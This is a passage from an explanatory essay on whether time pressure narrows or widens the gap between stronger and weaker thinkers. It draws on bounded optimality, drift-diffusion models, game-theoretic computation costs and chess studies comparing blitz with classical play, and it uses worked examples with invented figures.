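For the sorter, the universal program runs the quick procedure twice and then the slow one. On the machine four times as fast, it scores about 0.58, nearly twice the original machine's best score of 0.30. On the original machine it scores only 0.24, because the slow procedure would finish after 11 seconds, and the next letter always arrives before then.

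A designer who can wait for faster hardware can reasonably ignore a constant factor in speed, but in a race that factor can decide the result. If two machines run the same program, one four times as fast as the other, and each letter goes to whichever machine reads it first, the slower one gets nothing. In ordinary complexity theory, giving a program four times as long is equivalent to giving it a machine four times as fast. Russell and Subramanian point out that this equivalence fails when results depend on timing. Making up for a slow machine would then require slowing down the entire environment.

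### A fast system and a slow one

The sorter's best program for an uncertain deadline starts with a fast procedure and continues with a slower one. Many psychologists similarly describe human thinking as a combination of a fast, error-prone "System 1" and a slow, more accurate "System 2". In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask why there should be two systems rather than one or many. More systems make it easier to fit the effort to the problem, but choosing between them also takes time and effort. The best number depends on how much the agent's problems vary and on how hard it is to tell which system suits a problem.

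In an invented example, a fast system makes decisions worth 60 points in under a second, while a slow one makes decisions worth 90 points in five seconds. Half of the agent's problems allow one second and half allow ten. With only the fast system, the agent averages 60. With only the slow one, it averages 45 because it misses every short deadline. With both, it averages 75 minus whatever it loses by choosing between them, so having both is better as long as that loss is below 15 points. If every problem allowed ten seconds, the agent would do best with the slow system alone, and effort spent on choosing would be wasted.

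Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, had already studied single choices between two options and planning a series of actions with uncertain results. When having two systems was best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. Having more systems has a drawback even if the agent does not reason about which to use, because an agent that learns by trial and error takes longer to learn when it has more systems to try, and its mistakes in the meantime can be serious.

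Milli and colleagues conclude that people's inconsistent judgements may reflect a sensible use of limited resources, and so are not good evidence of irrationality. Their models explain why combining a fast system with a slow one could be the best design, but it is harder to establish that this is why people think in this way. Some AI agents also pair a fast model with a slower one. Better deliberation doesn't have to make an agent slower in an emergency, because the agent can use the fast system then and the slow one when there is time.

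### Unknown environments and rival agents

A program that is optimal in one environment may do poorly in another. Quick-then-medium is the sorter's best program when the next letter may come at any time within ten seconds. If letters instead arrive every eight seconds, that program scores 0.5, while the slow procedure would score 0.7. In the mail-sorting example, each letter is also a separate episode, so an error on one doesn't affect the next. In a war or a business, early mistakes can change every later decision.

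The definition also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the best program. An optimal list for the sorter can always run from the least accurate procedure to the most accurate, but with 40 networks that still leaves 2<sup>40</sup> lists, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm avoids checking them all by building longer lists out of the best shorter ones. This works because the programs are so simple, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve with a wider range of programs. A designer may still get close with procedures learned from experience. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the quality estimates are accurate to within ε<sub>q</sub>, the finished program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>. However, the learning happens beforehand, and the program's score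 doesn't include the resources it uses.

The definition also treats the machine as fixed, but real agents can often improve theirs. *Bounds of Bounded Optimality* (2023) argues that some limits on human thinking can change, and that one role of cognition is to change them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the related point that building a resource can serve an agent's goal by supporting later decisions. An agent that spends time on a better tool may look inefficient until it needs the tool.

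In a contest, bounded optimality's more serious limitation is that it compares the programs one machine could run, while a rival can change its own program in response. In Halpern and Pass's model, several players each choose a program, and the computation it uses lowers the player's payoff. A player's payoff may also depend on how much the others compute, for example on whose program finishes first. Sometimes no choice of programs is stable. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random takes slightly more computation than always playing the same move. Against an opponent who plays at random, a player therefore does better by always playing rock, say. But an opponent who notices this will switch to paper, and the players never settle on a pair of programs.

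Greater capacity can even leave both sides worse off. In Halpern and Pass's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if they cooperate and lose 3 each if they both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other loses 5. When they play a known number of rounds and computation carries no penalty, each can reason backwards from the last round, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Over ten rounds, each loses 30 points. If the penalty for keeping track of the round number is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both play tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's previous move. Leaving aside the model's discount on later rounds, each then earns 30. If only one player faces the penalty, the other can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, finishing with 32 points to the first player's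 22. The extra capacity therefore helps a player who alone has it, but hurts both players if both have it. This is compatible with the argument that added capacity cannot lower the best achievable score, because that argument holds the environment fixed, and here the environment includes the other player's program.

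## Does time pressure shrink the gap between a better and a worse thinker?

Time pressure can narrow the gap between two agents, widen it or reverse their order, depending on what makes one agent better, how much time there is and how the contest rewards performance. The examples below use invented agents and figures. At first, both agents lose the same amount for each minute of thought and start from equally good first guesses, and neither's payoff depends on how the other does.

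### When one agent improves twice as fast

Suppose the quality of a decision after *t* minutes is 100(1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>), the curve used earlier to find the best time to stop. A slow agent has *k* = 1 and a fast agent has *k* = 2. Each stops thinking when the downsides of continuing would outweigh the gain in decision quality.

| Cost per minute | Slow agent: net value (thinking time) | Fast agent: net value (thinking time) | Fast agent's lead | Ratio of net values |
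|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 (4.6 min) | 96.9 (2.6 min) | 2.5 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 67.0 (2.3 min) | 80.0 (1.5 min) | 13.0 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 15.3 (0.7 min) | 40.3 (0.7 min) | 25.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0 (none) | 15.3 (0.3 min) | 15.3 | – |
| 200 | 0 (none) | 0 (none) | 0 | – |

The fast agent's lead over the slow one grows tenfold as the cost per minute of thinking rises from 1 to 50, then falls to zero as the cost rises further. Each small increase in the cost takes more from whichever agent thinks for longer. That is the slow agent at costs below 50 and the fast agent at costs above 50, where the slow one hardly thinks at all. The lead peaks at 50, where both think for about 42 seconds. A fixed deadline has a similar effect. The fast agent leads by 9 points after 6 seconds, 25 after 42 seconds and less than 1 after five minutes.

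The ratio of the two payoffs, however, keeps growing until the slow agent's payoff reaches zero, at a cost of 100 per minute. Time pressure therefore increases the fast agent's advantage for as long as both agents find it worthwhile to think if we measure that advantage as a ratio, but only at costs below 50 if we measure it as a difference. The difference is the natural measure if payoffs add up, and the ratio is the natural measure if the agents will split something in proportion to what they have earned.

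In this model, doubling an agent's speed has the same effect as halving its cost per minute, so under the same time pressure a faster agent gives up less for the same improvement. The fast agent nets 15.3 points at a cost of 100, the same as the slow agent nets at 50.

### Gathering evidence against a deadline

Many decisions are a choice between two options on the basis of noisy evidence. In one common experiment, people watch a field of moving dots, most of them moving at random, and judge which way the rest are going. Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, compare with several rivals. The agent keeps a running total, x, of the evidence for one option over the other. It starts at zero and changes in each short interval by

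dx = A dt + s dW

where A is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence for the correct option builds up. The term s dW is random noise of size s. At the deadline, T, the agent picks whichever option the total favours. Its chance of being right is

Φ(a√T), with a = A/s

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is 84 percent and Φ(2) is 98 percent. The square root appears because evidence grows in proportion to time, while accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. Doubling *a* therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the time.

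The next table compares a weaker agent, with *a* = 1, and a stronger one, with *a* = 2, when time is in minutes.

| Deadline | Weaker agent correct | Stronger agent correct | Lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 54.0% | 57.9% | 3.9 |
| 6 seconds | 62.4% | 73.6% | 11.2 |
| 28 seconds | 75.2% | 91.3% | 16.1 |
| 1 minute | 84.1% | 97.7% | 13.6 |
| 4 minutes | 97.7% | 99.997% | 2.3 |

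The stronger agent's lead in accuracy again rises and then falls as deadlines lengthen, because both agents are guessing when they have almost no time and are nearly always right when they have plenty. The lead never exceeds about 16 percentage points, but this measure understates the difference at long deadlines. With four minutes per decision, the weaker agent makes a mistake about once in 44 decisions and the stronger one about once in 32,000.

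If the agents may answer whenever they like, the stronger one can use its advantage to answer sooner instead of more accurately. By Bogacz and colleagues' formulas, an agent that stops as soon as its evidence is strong enough for 90 percent accuracy needs 53 seconds on average if *a* = 1 and 13 seconds, about a quarter as long, if *a* = 2.

Running the same process on hardware twice as fast doubles the amount of evidence gathered by the deadline. That raises *a* by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and the largest lead it can produce is 8 points (88 percent against 80). To double *a* by speed alone, the hardware would have to run four times as fast. In people, a high drift rate seems to reflect mainly skill at picking out the relevant evidence, rather than raw speed. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than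 speed*, separated efficiency from speed by fitting a second model in which evidence for the right and wrong answers builds up in separate totals. They defined speed as the average rate of the two totals and efficiency as the difference between their rates. Across three samples, drift rate correlated at 0.59 to 0.89 with efficiency and at only 0.14 to 0.35 with speed. On a demanding memory task, efficiency accounted for about a fifth of the variation in general cognitive ability among both adults and children, and speed for less than 1 percent.

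The lead vanishes at long deadlines only if more time would eventually remove every error. Bogacz and colleagues note that people rarely achieve perfect accuracy even with unlimited time. One possible reason is that old evidence fades as new evidence arrives. If it fades at a rate ℓ, accuracy cannot exceed Φ(a√(2/ℓ)). With ℓ = 2 per minute, the weaker agent levels off at 84 percent and the stronger at 98 percent, so a gap of nearly 14 points remains however long they think. Accuracy also has a ceiling if the agent misreads some problems so badly that its evidence builds up for the wrong answer. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019) analyses a task in which the correct answer switches at random while the observer is still listening. Even an ideal observer's accuracy also levels off below 100 percent there, because the answer may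 have switched just before the deadline.

### A quick agent against a deep one

In both examples the better agent is ahead at every moment. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program whose performance profile is never below another's does at least as well when the deadline is uncertain. A shared deadline can put the weaker agent ahead only if the two profiles cross.

Suppose that after t minutes of thought, the quality of a deep agent's decision is 100(1 − e<sup>−0.5t</sup>) and that of a quick agent's is 60(1 − e<sup>−4t</sup>). The quick agent gets close to its limit of 60 within a minute.

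| Time allowed | Deep agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 22 | 52 |
| 1 minute | 39 | 59 |
| 2 minutes | 63 | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 92 | 60 |

The quick agent leads until about 1.8 minutes. If there is no deadline but each minute deducts points, the quick agent leads once the deduction exceeds about 9.3 points per minute. At a deduction of 1 point per minute, the deep agent nets 90 points and the quick one 58. At 20 points per minute, the deep agent nets 23 and the quick one 43. Examiners who allowed one minute and five minutes per question would rank the two agents in opposite orders, and neither would be mistaken. The rankings of some AI models also reverse in this way in timed tests.

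The deep agent falls behind only because it has no quick method. If it could also use the quick agent's method, a tight deadline would remove its lead but not put it behind.

### Better first guesses

So far both agents have started from the same first guess. Now suppose they improve equally fast, with *k* = 1, but one agent's first guess is worth 40 points and the other's is worth 0. The head start is equivalent to 31 extra seconds of thinking. With a deadline of *t* minutes, the lead is 40e<sup>−t</sup> points. The better guesser is 40 points ahead if both must act at once, 15 ahead after a minute and 2 ahead after three minutes, so a shorter deadline always widens its lead.

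The better guesser's lead also grows as the penalty for time rises. It leads by 0.5 points at a penalty of 1 per minute, by 5 at 10 and by 26 at 50. From 100 upwards, its lead stays at its maximum of 40 points because neither agent thinks at all. By contrast, the agent that improved twice as fast had no lead left at a penalty of 200.

Some evidence suggests that people who reason well also give better quick answers. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, proposed that intuition accounts for part of their success, which psychologists have usually attributed to deliberation. The experiments in *The smart intuitor* tested this by asking people for two answers to each problem. They gave the first under time pressure while also doing another mental task, and the second after time to deliberate. Cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with getting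 the first answer right, but at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer.

The result may depend on the kind of problem. Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024) gave 100 people abstract pattern puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Some answered correctly at once, but most of the time people had to deliberate. Good intuitions also take years to form. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which adolescents relied heavily on slow, deliberate thinking until their correct intuitions matured. An able adult's good first guess may therefore result partly from thinking done long before.

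A first guess can also mislead. The drift-diffusion model represents it as a starting point other than zero, which, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, can stand for prior information or for a habit of repeating past actions. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) includes such a starting point, x<sub>0</sub>, in a model of human operators who must decide by a deadline. If the total starts at x<sub>0</sub>, the chance of being right becomes

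Φ(a√T + b/√T), with b = x<sub>0</sub>/s

The second term matters most when T is small. Suppose the stronger agent (*a* = 2) starts out leaning toward the wrong answer (*b* = −0.5), while the weaker one (*a* = 1) has no leaning. After 15 seconds the stronger agent is right 50 percent of the time and the weaker one 69 percent. They are equally accurate at 30 seconds, and after a minute the stronger agent is right 93 percent of the time and the weaker one 84 percent. An expert may face this problem when a situation looks familiar but isn't. With enough time the expert would notice the difference, but under pressure a novice with no habits may do better.

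### Tasks with no ceiling

All the payoffs so far have had an upper limit, which partly explains why a little time pressure widened the gap between the slow and the fast agent. When there was almost no pressure, both came close to 100, so the fast agent had little left to gain. Some tasks have no obvious limit. An engineer can keep improving a design for years, although the improvements get smaller.

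To represent this, let quality be 100 ln(1 + kt), which keeps rising but ever more slowly. Suppose again that the slow agent has *k* = 1 and the fast one *k* = 2, and that both stop at the best moment. The fast agent then leads by 69.3 − c/2 points for any cost *c* up to 100 per minute. Its lead falls from 69 points at a cost of 1 to 64 at 10, 44 at 50 and 19 at 100, and disappears at 200. Every increase in time pressure up to that point narrows the gap. If deliberation costs reduce the advantage of intelligence anywhere, they should do so in open-ended tasks like this, where both agents start from the same point and lose the same amount for each minute they wait. Even so, the fast agent's payoff rises from 1.2 times the slow agent's at a cost of 1 to 3.3 times at a cost of 50.

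### When the first to act takes everything

Extra time does not close the gap between a faster and a slower agent when only the first to solve a problem is rewarded. Suppose an agent's chance of having solved the problem within *t* minutes is 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>, with *k* = 1 for the slow agent and *k* = 2 for the fast one. If each agent benefits from its own solution, the fast agent's advantage disappears in the long run because both eventually succeed. But if only the first solution is rewarded, the fast agent wins two-thirds of the time even with no deadline, and an agent ten times as fast as its rival would win 10 times out of 11. A tight deadline still narrows the gap, because often neither agent finishes. The fast agent's chance of winning exceeds the slow one's by 9 percentage points with a 6-second deadline, 29 with a 42-second one and 33 with unlimited time.

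Competitors can often act before they are sure. Russell and Subramanian mention the researcher who must decide whether to publish a paper now or improve it and risk being scooped. Suppose each agent gets a single attempt at the prize, and its chance of success after *t* minutes is 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>. If the attempt fails, the rival can wait until it is certain and then collect the prize. Each agent would rather let the other go first until their chances of success add up to 100 percent, and would rather go first after that. Both should therefore act when the sum reaches 100 percent, which happens after 29 seconds, when the fast agent's chance is 62 percent and the slow one's is 38 percent. The fast agent gets the prize 62 percent of the time, whichever of them goes first. The time pressure comes entirely from the rivalry, since there is no deadline or penalty for taking time, and either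 agent alone could have thought until it was almost certain.

Deliberation may almost disappear when choosing hastily is much less risky than choosing second. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, simulated the evolution of agents that choose between urns whose average payouts range from 1 to 4. In the mildest version, an agent knew what its own urn was worth and could sample another as often as it liked before choosing. The evolved agents earned 3.12 on average, compared with 2.5 for choosing at random, and they took more samples when the payouts were more variable. In the harshest version, two agents sampled each other's urns, and the first to decide could seize the rival's urn and leave its own behind. The agents evolved to decide after a single sample, however unreliable that sample was.

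These agents earned 2.49 on average, which Hintze and colleagues point out is no better than random choice. But two agents that can only swap urns will always average about 2.5 between them, however well they choose. Better evidence of the harm is that the evolved agents chose no better than randomly generated opponents, whereas in the mildest version they did much better. The ability to weigh many samples didn't help in the harshest version because no agent relied on more than one. An agent that could learn more from its single sample, or take several in the time its rival took one, would presumably still have had an advantage.

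People respond to rivals in a similar way. In *Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014), players who were sampling uncertain options cut their search to almost the minimum when a competitor could take the better one first.

### Small leads over many decisions

In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting model, the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs for each letter, so a lead of 2 points per letter becomes a lead of 200 points after 100 letters. In other settings, small leads can have much larger effects.

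One such setting is growth. Suppose the slow and fast agents from the first example start with equal resources and each make 100 decisions, and each decision increases an agent's resources by a percentage equal to a tenth of its net value. At a cost of 10 per minute, the slow agent's resources grow by 6.7 percent per decision and the fast agent's by 8 percent, so the fast agent ends up with 3.4 times as much as the slow one. That ratio is 1.25 at a cost of 1 per minute, 11 at 50, and 4.6 at 100, and at 200 the two are still equal. Compounding greatly magnifies an existing lead, but it barely changes the level of time pressure at which the lead is largest.

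Another case is a plan that fails if any step goes wrong. In the evidence model, the stronger agent was only 2.3 percentage points more accurate with four minutes per decision. But in a plan of 100 such decisions, the stronger agent succeeds 99.7 percent of the time and the weaker one 10 percent. With one minute per decision, the stronger agent succeeds 10 percent of the time and the weaker one practically never. With 28 seconds, where the lead on a single decision was largest, both almost always fail. So for long plans, the stronger agent's advantage is greatest when there is plenty of time.

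Hurry can also increase the number of decisions. Suppose the same two agents have ten minutes, and whoever makes more correct decisions wins, with ties decided by a coin toss. If they make ten decisions of one minute each, the stronger agent wins about 85 percent of the time. If they make 1,000 decisions of 0.6 seconds each, its lead in accuracy falls from 14 percentage points to 4, but it wins about 96 percent of the time because luck mostly cancels out over so many decisions. The faster pace makes the contest more one-sided even though the agents are more equal on each decision. This calculation assumes that the agents spend all their time weighing evidence. In practice, perception and movement also take time, and if those alone took 0.6 seconds, both agents would be guessing.

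It also assumes that the decisions don't affect each other, which is rarely true when they are made under a shared time limit. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied more than 80,000 moves by chess professionals rated at least 2,500, in games where each player had at least two hours. Time spent on one move is not available for later ones, and for every minute less on the clock, players spent about six seconds less on the next move. A faster thinker can save time on easy moves and use it on hard ones, so their advantage may not show up in the moves they play quickly.

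Sunde and colleagues also found that, in equally difficult positions, each extra minute of thought went with a 1.6 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move, as judged by a chess engine. The extra thought didn't necessarily make the moves worse, since players stop early when they see a good move at once and think longest when they are unsure. Among moves that took equally long in equally difficult positions, those played with more time left on the clock were slightly better. Comparing quick and slow decisions therefore cannot show how much time pressure harms a player, or whether it harms strong players less than weak ones. That requires comparing the same players under different time limits.

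## Does time pressure level human skill?

Chess players compete at several speeds, and both players in a game usually start with the same amount of time. Each player has at least two hours in classical chess, between 10 and 60 minutes in rapid, and between 3 and 10 minutes in blitz. If time pressure levels skill, the stronger player should take a smaller share of the points in blitz than in classical games.

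Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that the difference in skill between two opponents predicted the result less well as time limits became tighter, both in games on an online chess server and in world championship matches. Psychologists usually divide chess skill into a slow process, searching through possible moves and replies, and a fast one, recognizing familiar patterns on the board. The results suggested that strong players rely on slow processes at least as much as weak players do. Many psychologists had believed that strong players owe their advantage mainly to the fast process, in which case a short clock should hurt them less than it hurts weaker players.

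Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used three samples of blitz tournaments to show how much of stronger players' advantage survives time pressure. Players had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the normal time. Performance in these tournaments accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in the players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) gives Burns's range as 64 to 81 percent and argues that the unexplained 19 to 36 percent is still sizeable.

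### How both findings can be true

A correlation does not change if every gap between players shrinks by the same proportion. If each rating gap were three-quarters as large in blitz as in classical chess, a player with a 200-point classical lead would score about 70 percent in blitz instead of 76, but classical ratings would still predict blitz ratings perfectly. Burns also found levelling, although it was weaker among stronger players.

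Burns's percentages also don't divide chess skill into a fast part and a slow part. Some of the unexplained variance must be luck, since a tournament has a limited number of games. Players who recognize patterns well probably tend to search well too, so their blitz results partly predict how well they search with more time. Blitz also allows some search, since five minutes is about 7.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game.

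Blunders are one likely cause of the levelling. In *Response time distributions in rapid chess*, Sigman, Etchemendy and colleagues (2010) argue that time pressure favours the best players' pattern recognition but also makes everyone blunder more, which tends to even out the game. In the three-minute games they analysed, weaker players blundered more often than stronger ones, but the difference was too small to tell a player's level from their blunder count.

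Strong chess players in very fast games can still play better than weaker players who have much more time. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of moves from the chess website Lichess and divided the players at each time limit into fifths by rating. The bottom fifth made larger mistakes, on average, in 15-minute games than the top fifth made in 30-second games, despite having 30 times as long.

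Across all skill levels, players in Howard's 15-minute games took about 16 times as long per move as players in the 30-second games (14.1 seconds against 0.87 seconds). Their moves lost the equivalent of 0.87 pawns on average, compared with 1.23 in the faster games. This suggests strongly diminishing returns to extra time, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time because different people play at the two speeds.

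### Who gains most from extra time

Time pressure narrows the skill gap on average, but in some positions it widens it. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compares two positions that each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, the move that looks best at first sight is best, and players did not choose better moves in longer games. In the other, a deeper search finds a better move, which raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. In this second position, weaker players chose much better moves when they had more time. Stronger players improved too, but they already played well in the fastest games, so time pressure widened the gap.

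This fits the evidence-accumulation model, in which the stronger agent's lead in accuracy first grows and then shrinks as the deadline lengthens. In Kuperwajs and colleagues' second position, strong players needed only a few seconds, and extra time let the weaker players catch up. In a position that nobody can solve at a glance, the first extra minutes should help the stronger player more. Two positions are too few to show which kind is more common. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, mentions a study of about 200 million online moves in which masters sometimes gained more from extra time than less experienced players did.

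*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* describes an older experiment by Calderwood and colleagues that also seemed to show a widening gap. Three masters and three much weaker players played both blitz and slower games. The weaker players' moves got worse in blitz, while the masters' did not. But the sample was tiny, and the chess expert who graded the moves found no difference between the groups in the slower games, although their ratings implied that the masters would win almost every time. Since the grades did not reflect this large difference in skill, they are not a reliable measure of how time pressure changes it.

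Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, report that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his normal strength against about six grandmasters at once, even though dividing his attention among the boards left him far less time per move than in a tournament. This suggests that the very best players lose little when they have less time to search. However, the result measures one player's decline, not the gap between two players under the same time pressure.

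### Spending time where it pays

A player with a limited clock has to decide which moves are worth the time. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested how well people do this in 12.5 million Lichess games. They had the chess engine Stockfish analyse each position twice, once with a very shallow search and once with a search deep enough to play above grandmaster level. They defined the benefit of computation as how much playing the deeper search's move instead of the shallow one's raises the estimated chance of winning, ignoring the time left on the clocks.

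In one example, a shallow search selects capturing a pawn with the queen. A deeper search finds that this would let the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and selects offering an exchange of queens instead, so the benefit of the extra computation is large.

At all eleven time limits, players thought longer when computation was more beneficial. As the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Players also took longer when the obvious move was the best one but could easily have been wrong.

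The relation between the benefit of thinking and the time spent on it was stronger among higher-rated players, although Russek and colleagues call the increase modest. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced Stockfish's shallow search with a program trained to imitate lower-rated players. This addressed the concern that Stockfish's shallow choices might resemble a strong player's first impressions more than a weak player's, which would make strong players look better at using their time.

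Comparing how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left gives an estimate of how much using time lowers the chance of winning. Using a given number of seconds lowered it more when fewer remained. Players only partly adjusted for this. Their thinking times varied less with the remaining time than they would have if players had followed the estimates exactly.

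Sigman and colleagues found that in three-minute games, players rated above 1900 moved faster in the opening than those rated below 1400, and more slowly in the middle of the game. The stronger players also varied their thinking time more, probably because they adapted it to the position. By move 40, they had used 78 percent of their time, compared with 75 percent for the weaker players.

Howard asked whether players stop thinking about a move at the right moment, when the benefit of another second of thought equals the loss from having one second less on the clock. He estimated the loss from how a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down. To estimate the benefit, he matched each move with one the same player had made at the same stage of another game, from a position with a similar evaluation but under a different time limit. He then divided the difference in the quality of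 the two moves by the difference in time to get the benefit per second.

Each extra second of thought helps less than the last, so a comparison with faster games overstates the benefit of one more second. If even this overestimate is below the cost, players must be thinking for too long. Howard found this in 30-second and one-minute games and, with less certainty, in five-minute games. The estimated benefit was about half the cost, and a rough calculation suggested that players spent about 40 percent too long on their moves. For the least skilled players in the fastest games, the cost was three to six times the benefit. For the best players, Howard detected no imbalance at any time limit, though the test may have missed a small one.

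Weaker players are therefore at a further disadvantage when time is short, because they manage it less well. In one-minute games, Lichess beeps when a player has ten seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and made larger mistakes, and the weakest players responded most strongly. Since they had been spending too long on moves, Howard infers that the beep probably improved their chances of winning, although he cannot rule out that some then hurried too much. Better timing would still only slightly narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players. Differences in time management cannot explain why the bottom fifth play worse in 15 minutes than the top fifth do in 30 seconds.

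### Why faster moves are better moves

In classical chess, professionals' slower moves tend to be worse than their quick ones. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, extended their earlier study of this pattern to more than 215,000 moves, including moves from rapid and blitz games. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory, and counted a move as good if it matched Stockfish's choice.

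The researchers compared moves by the same player in the same game, adjusting for the time left on the clock, the amount of computation the engine needed and how far the best move stood out from the second best. In classical games, each extra minute of thought was still associated with a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of finding the best move. In blitz, the chance was about 0.9 percentage points lower for each extra second. These figures differ mostly because a minute is a much larger share of the available time in blitz. When the researchers sorted the moves in each format from the quickest tenth to the slowest, quality fell steadily and by similar amounts in all three formats.

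In the LMU Munich press release *Complex decisions* (2026), Uwe Sunde concludes that, for decisions of equal measurable difficulty, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". This describes the pattern fairly, but it doesn't mean that thinking longer made the decisions worse. The chess players chose when to stop, and they probably thought longest when they were unsure. Stockfish's measures of difficulty cannot fully correct for this, because a position that is simple for the engine may confuse a particular player.

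The evidence-accumulation model can produce the same pattern even though thinking always helps. Suppose half of a player's decisions are easy, with evidence building up at a rate of *a* = 2, and half are hard, with *a* = 0.5. The player cannot tell which is which and stops whenever the running total for either option reaches a fixed level, *h*. With time in minutes and both quantities measured relative to the noise, the chance of being right is

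1 / (1 + e<sup>−2ah</sup>)

and the average time taken is (h/a) tanh(ah). If *h* = 1, the player gets 98 percent of the easy decisions right, in 29 seconds on average, and 73 percent of the hard ones, in 55 seconds. The formula for accuracy doesn't include the time taken, so quick and slow answers to equally hard problems are equally accurate. But an observer who cannot separate easy decisions from hard ones would see this:

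| Time at which the player decides | Share of these decisions that are easy | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 68% | 90% |
| 1 minute | 34% | 82% |
| 2 minutes | 7% | 75% |

Slower decisions are less accurate because they are mostly the hard ones. If a coach responded to this pattern by making the player spend exactly 15 seconds on every decision, accuracy would drop from 98 to 84 percent on easy decisions and from 73 to 60 percent on hard ones.

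Accuracy can fall further if the player learns how hard a decision is while making it. Sunde and colleagues explain their results with a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki (2018), in which the agent does not know beforehand how much better one option is than the other. If the agent has thought for a long time and neither option looks clearly better, the two are probably close in value. Choosing the wrong one would then do little harm, and more thought is unlikely to show which is better, so the agent can sensibly accept weaker evidence than it required at the start. Its late decisions are therefore less accurate on average, even though it stops at the best possible time.

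Comparing games played under different time limits shows the effect of extra time more directly, because players do not adjust the limit from one move to the next. Howard used this comparison to separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the move, and found that more time led to better moves.

### Intelligence tests and slow answers

Chess ratings measure skill in one game, while intelligence tests are meant to measure a more general ability. Weigard and colleagues found that people who score higher on these tests tend to gather evidence more efficiently, which usually makes them faster, more accurate or both in simple timed decisions.

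On difficult problems, however, more intelligent people may take longer. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) reports on 650 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. Those with higher intelligence scores spent more time on the hard problems. This doesn't conflict with the chess results, because Sunde and colleagues compared different moves by the same player, while Schirner and colleagues compared different people. A person's slowest answers may be their worst even though people who persist with hard problems do better than people who give up or guess.

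The effect of a time limit should therefore depend on how hard the questions are. On easy questions, a tight limit favours people who gather evidence efficiently. On hard ones, it may cut off high scorers while they are still making progress but have little effect on lower scorers, if they would have stopped anyway. Time pressure could then widen the gap in scores on easy questions and narrow it on hard ones, even for the same group of people.

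Whether the more able person takes longer depends on whether a problem is hard for both people or only for the less able one, so neither finding shows that slowness itself is a sign of intelligence. In Kuperwajs and colleagues' second chess position, weaker players increased their thinking time most when more time was available, probably because the stronger players had already found a good move.

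### Differences larger than those between people

These studies cover only part of the range of possible ability, and some cover very little of it. Sunde and colleagues found no sign that the relation between speed and quality depended on a player's strength, but all their players were rated at least 2,500. The highest-rated player in the world in August 2025, at 2,839, would be expected to score about 88 percent against a player rated 2,500. Online games cover a far wider range, from beginners to masters, but still only among humans.

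The Elo formula gives one reason to expect levelling to matter less when the difference in ability is very large. Suppose a fast clock halved every rating lead, which is an invented figure and probably a severe one:

| Lead on a slow clock | Expected score | Lead on a fast clock | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 76% | 100 points | 64% |
| 400 points | 91% | 200 points | 76% |
| 800 points | 99% | 400 points | 91% |
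| 1,600 points | 99.99% | 800 points | 99% |

If time pressure shrinks every rating lead by the same proportion, it lowers the expected score of a player with a 200-point lead by about 12 percentage points, but that of a player with a 1,600-point lead by only about 1. But the human data don't show that the shrinkage stays proportional for leads that large. How much of a very large lead would remain in one-minute games would depend on whether it came from better first guesses or from plans that take hours to find.

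People also differ mainly in what they have learned and how efficiently they use evidence. Their brains are built from the same kind of cells, which work at roughly similar speeds, so two people with the same time on the clock can do broadly similar amounts of thinking. The chess studies are therefore good evidence about opponents who differ in skill but hardly in speed, and much weaker evidence about an opponent that thinks far faster. An agent that ran the same mental steps a thousand times as fast could do nearly 17 minutes' worth of human thinking in one second.

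## What happens when only the human is short of time?

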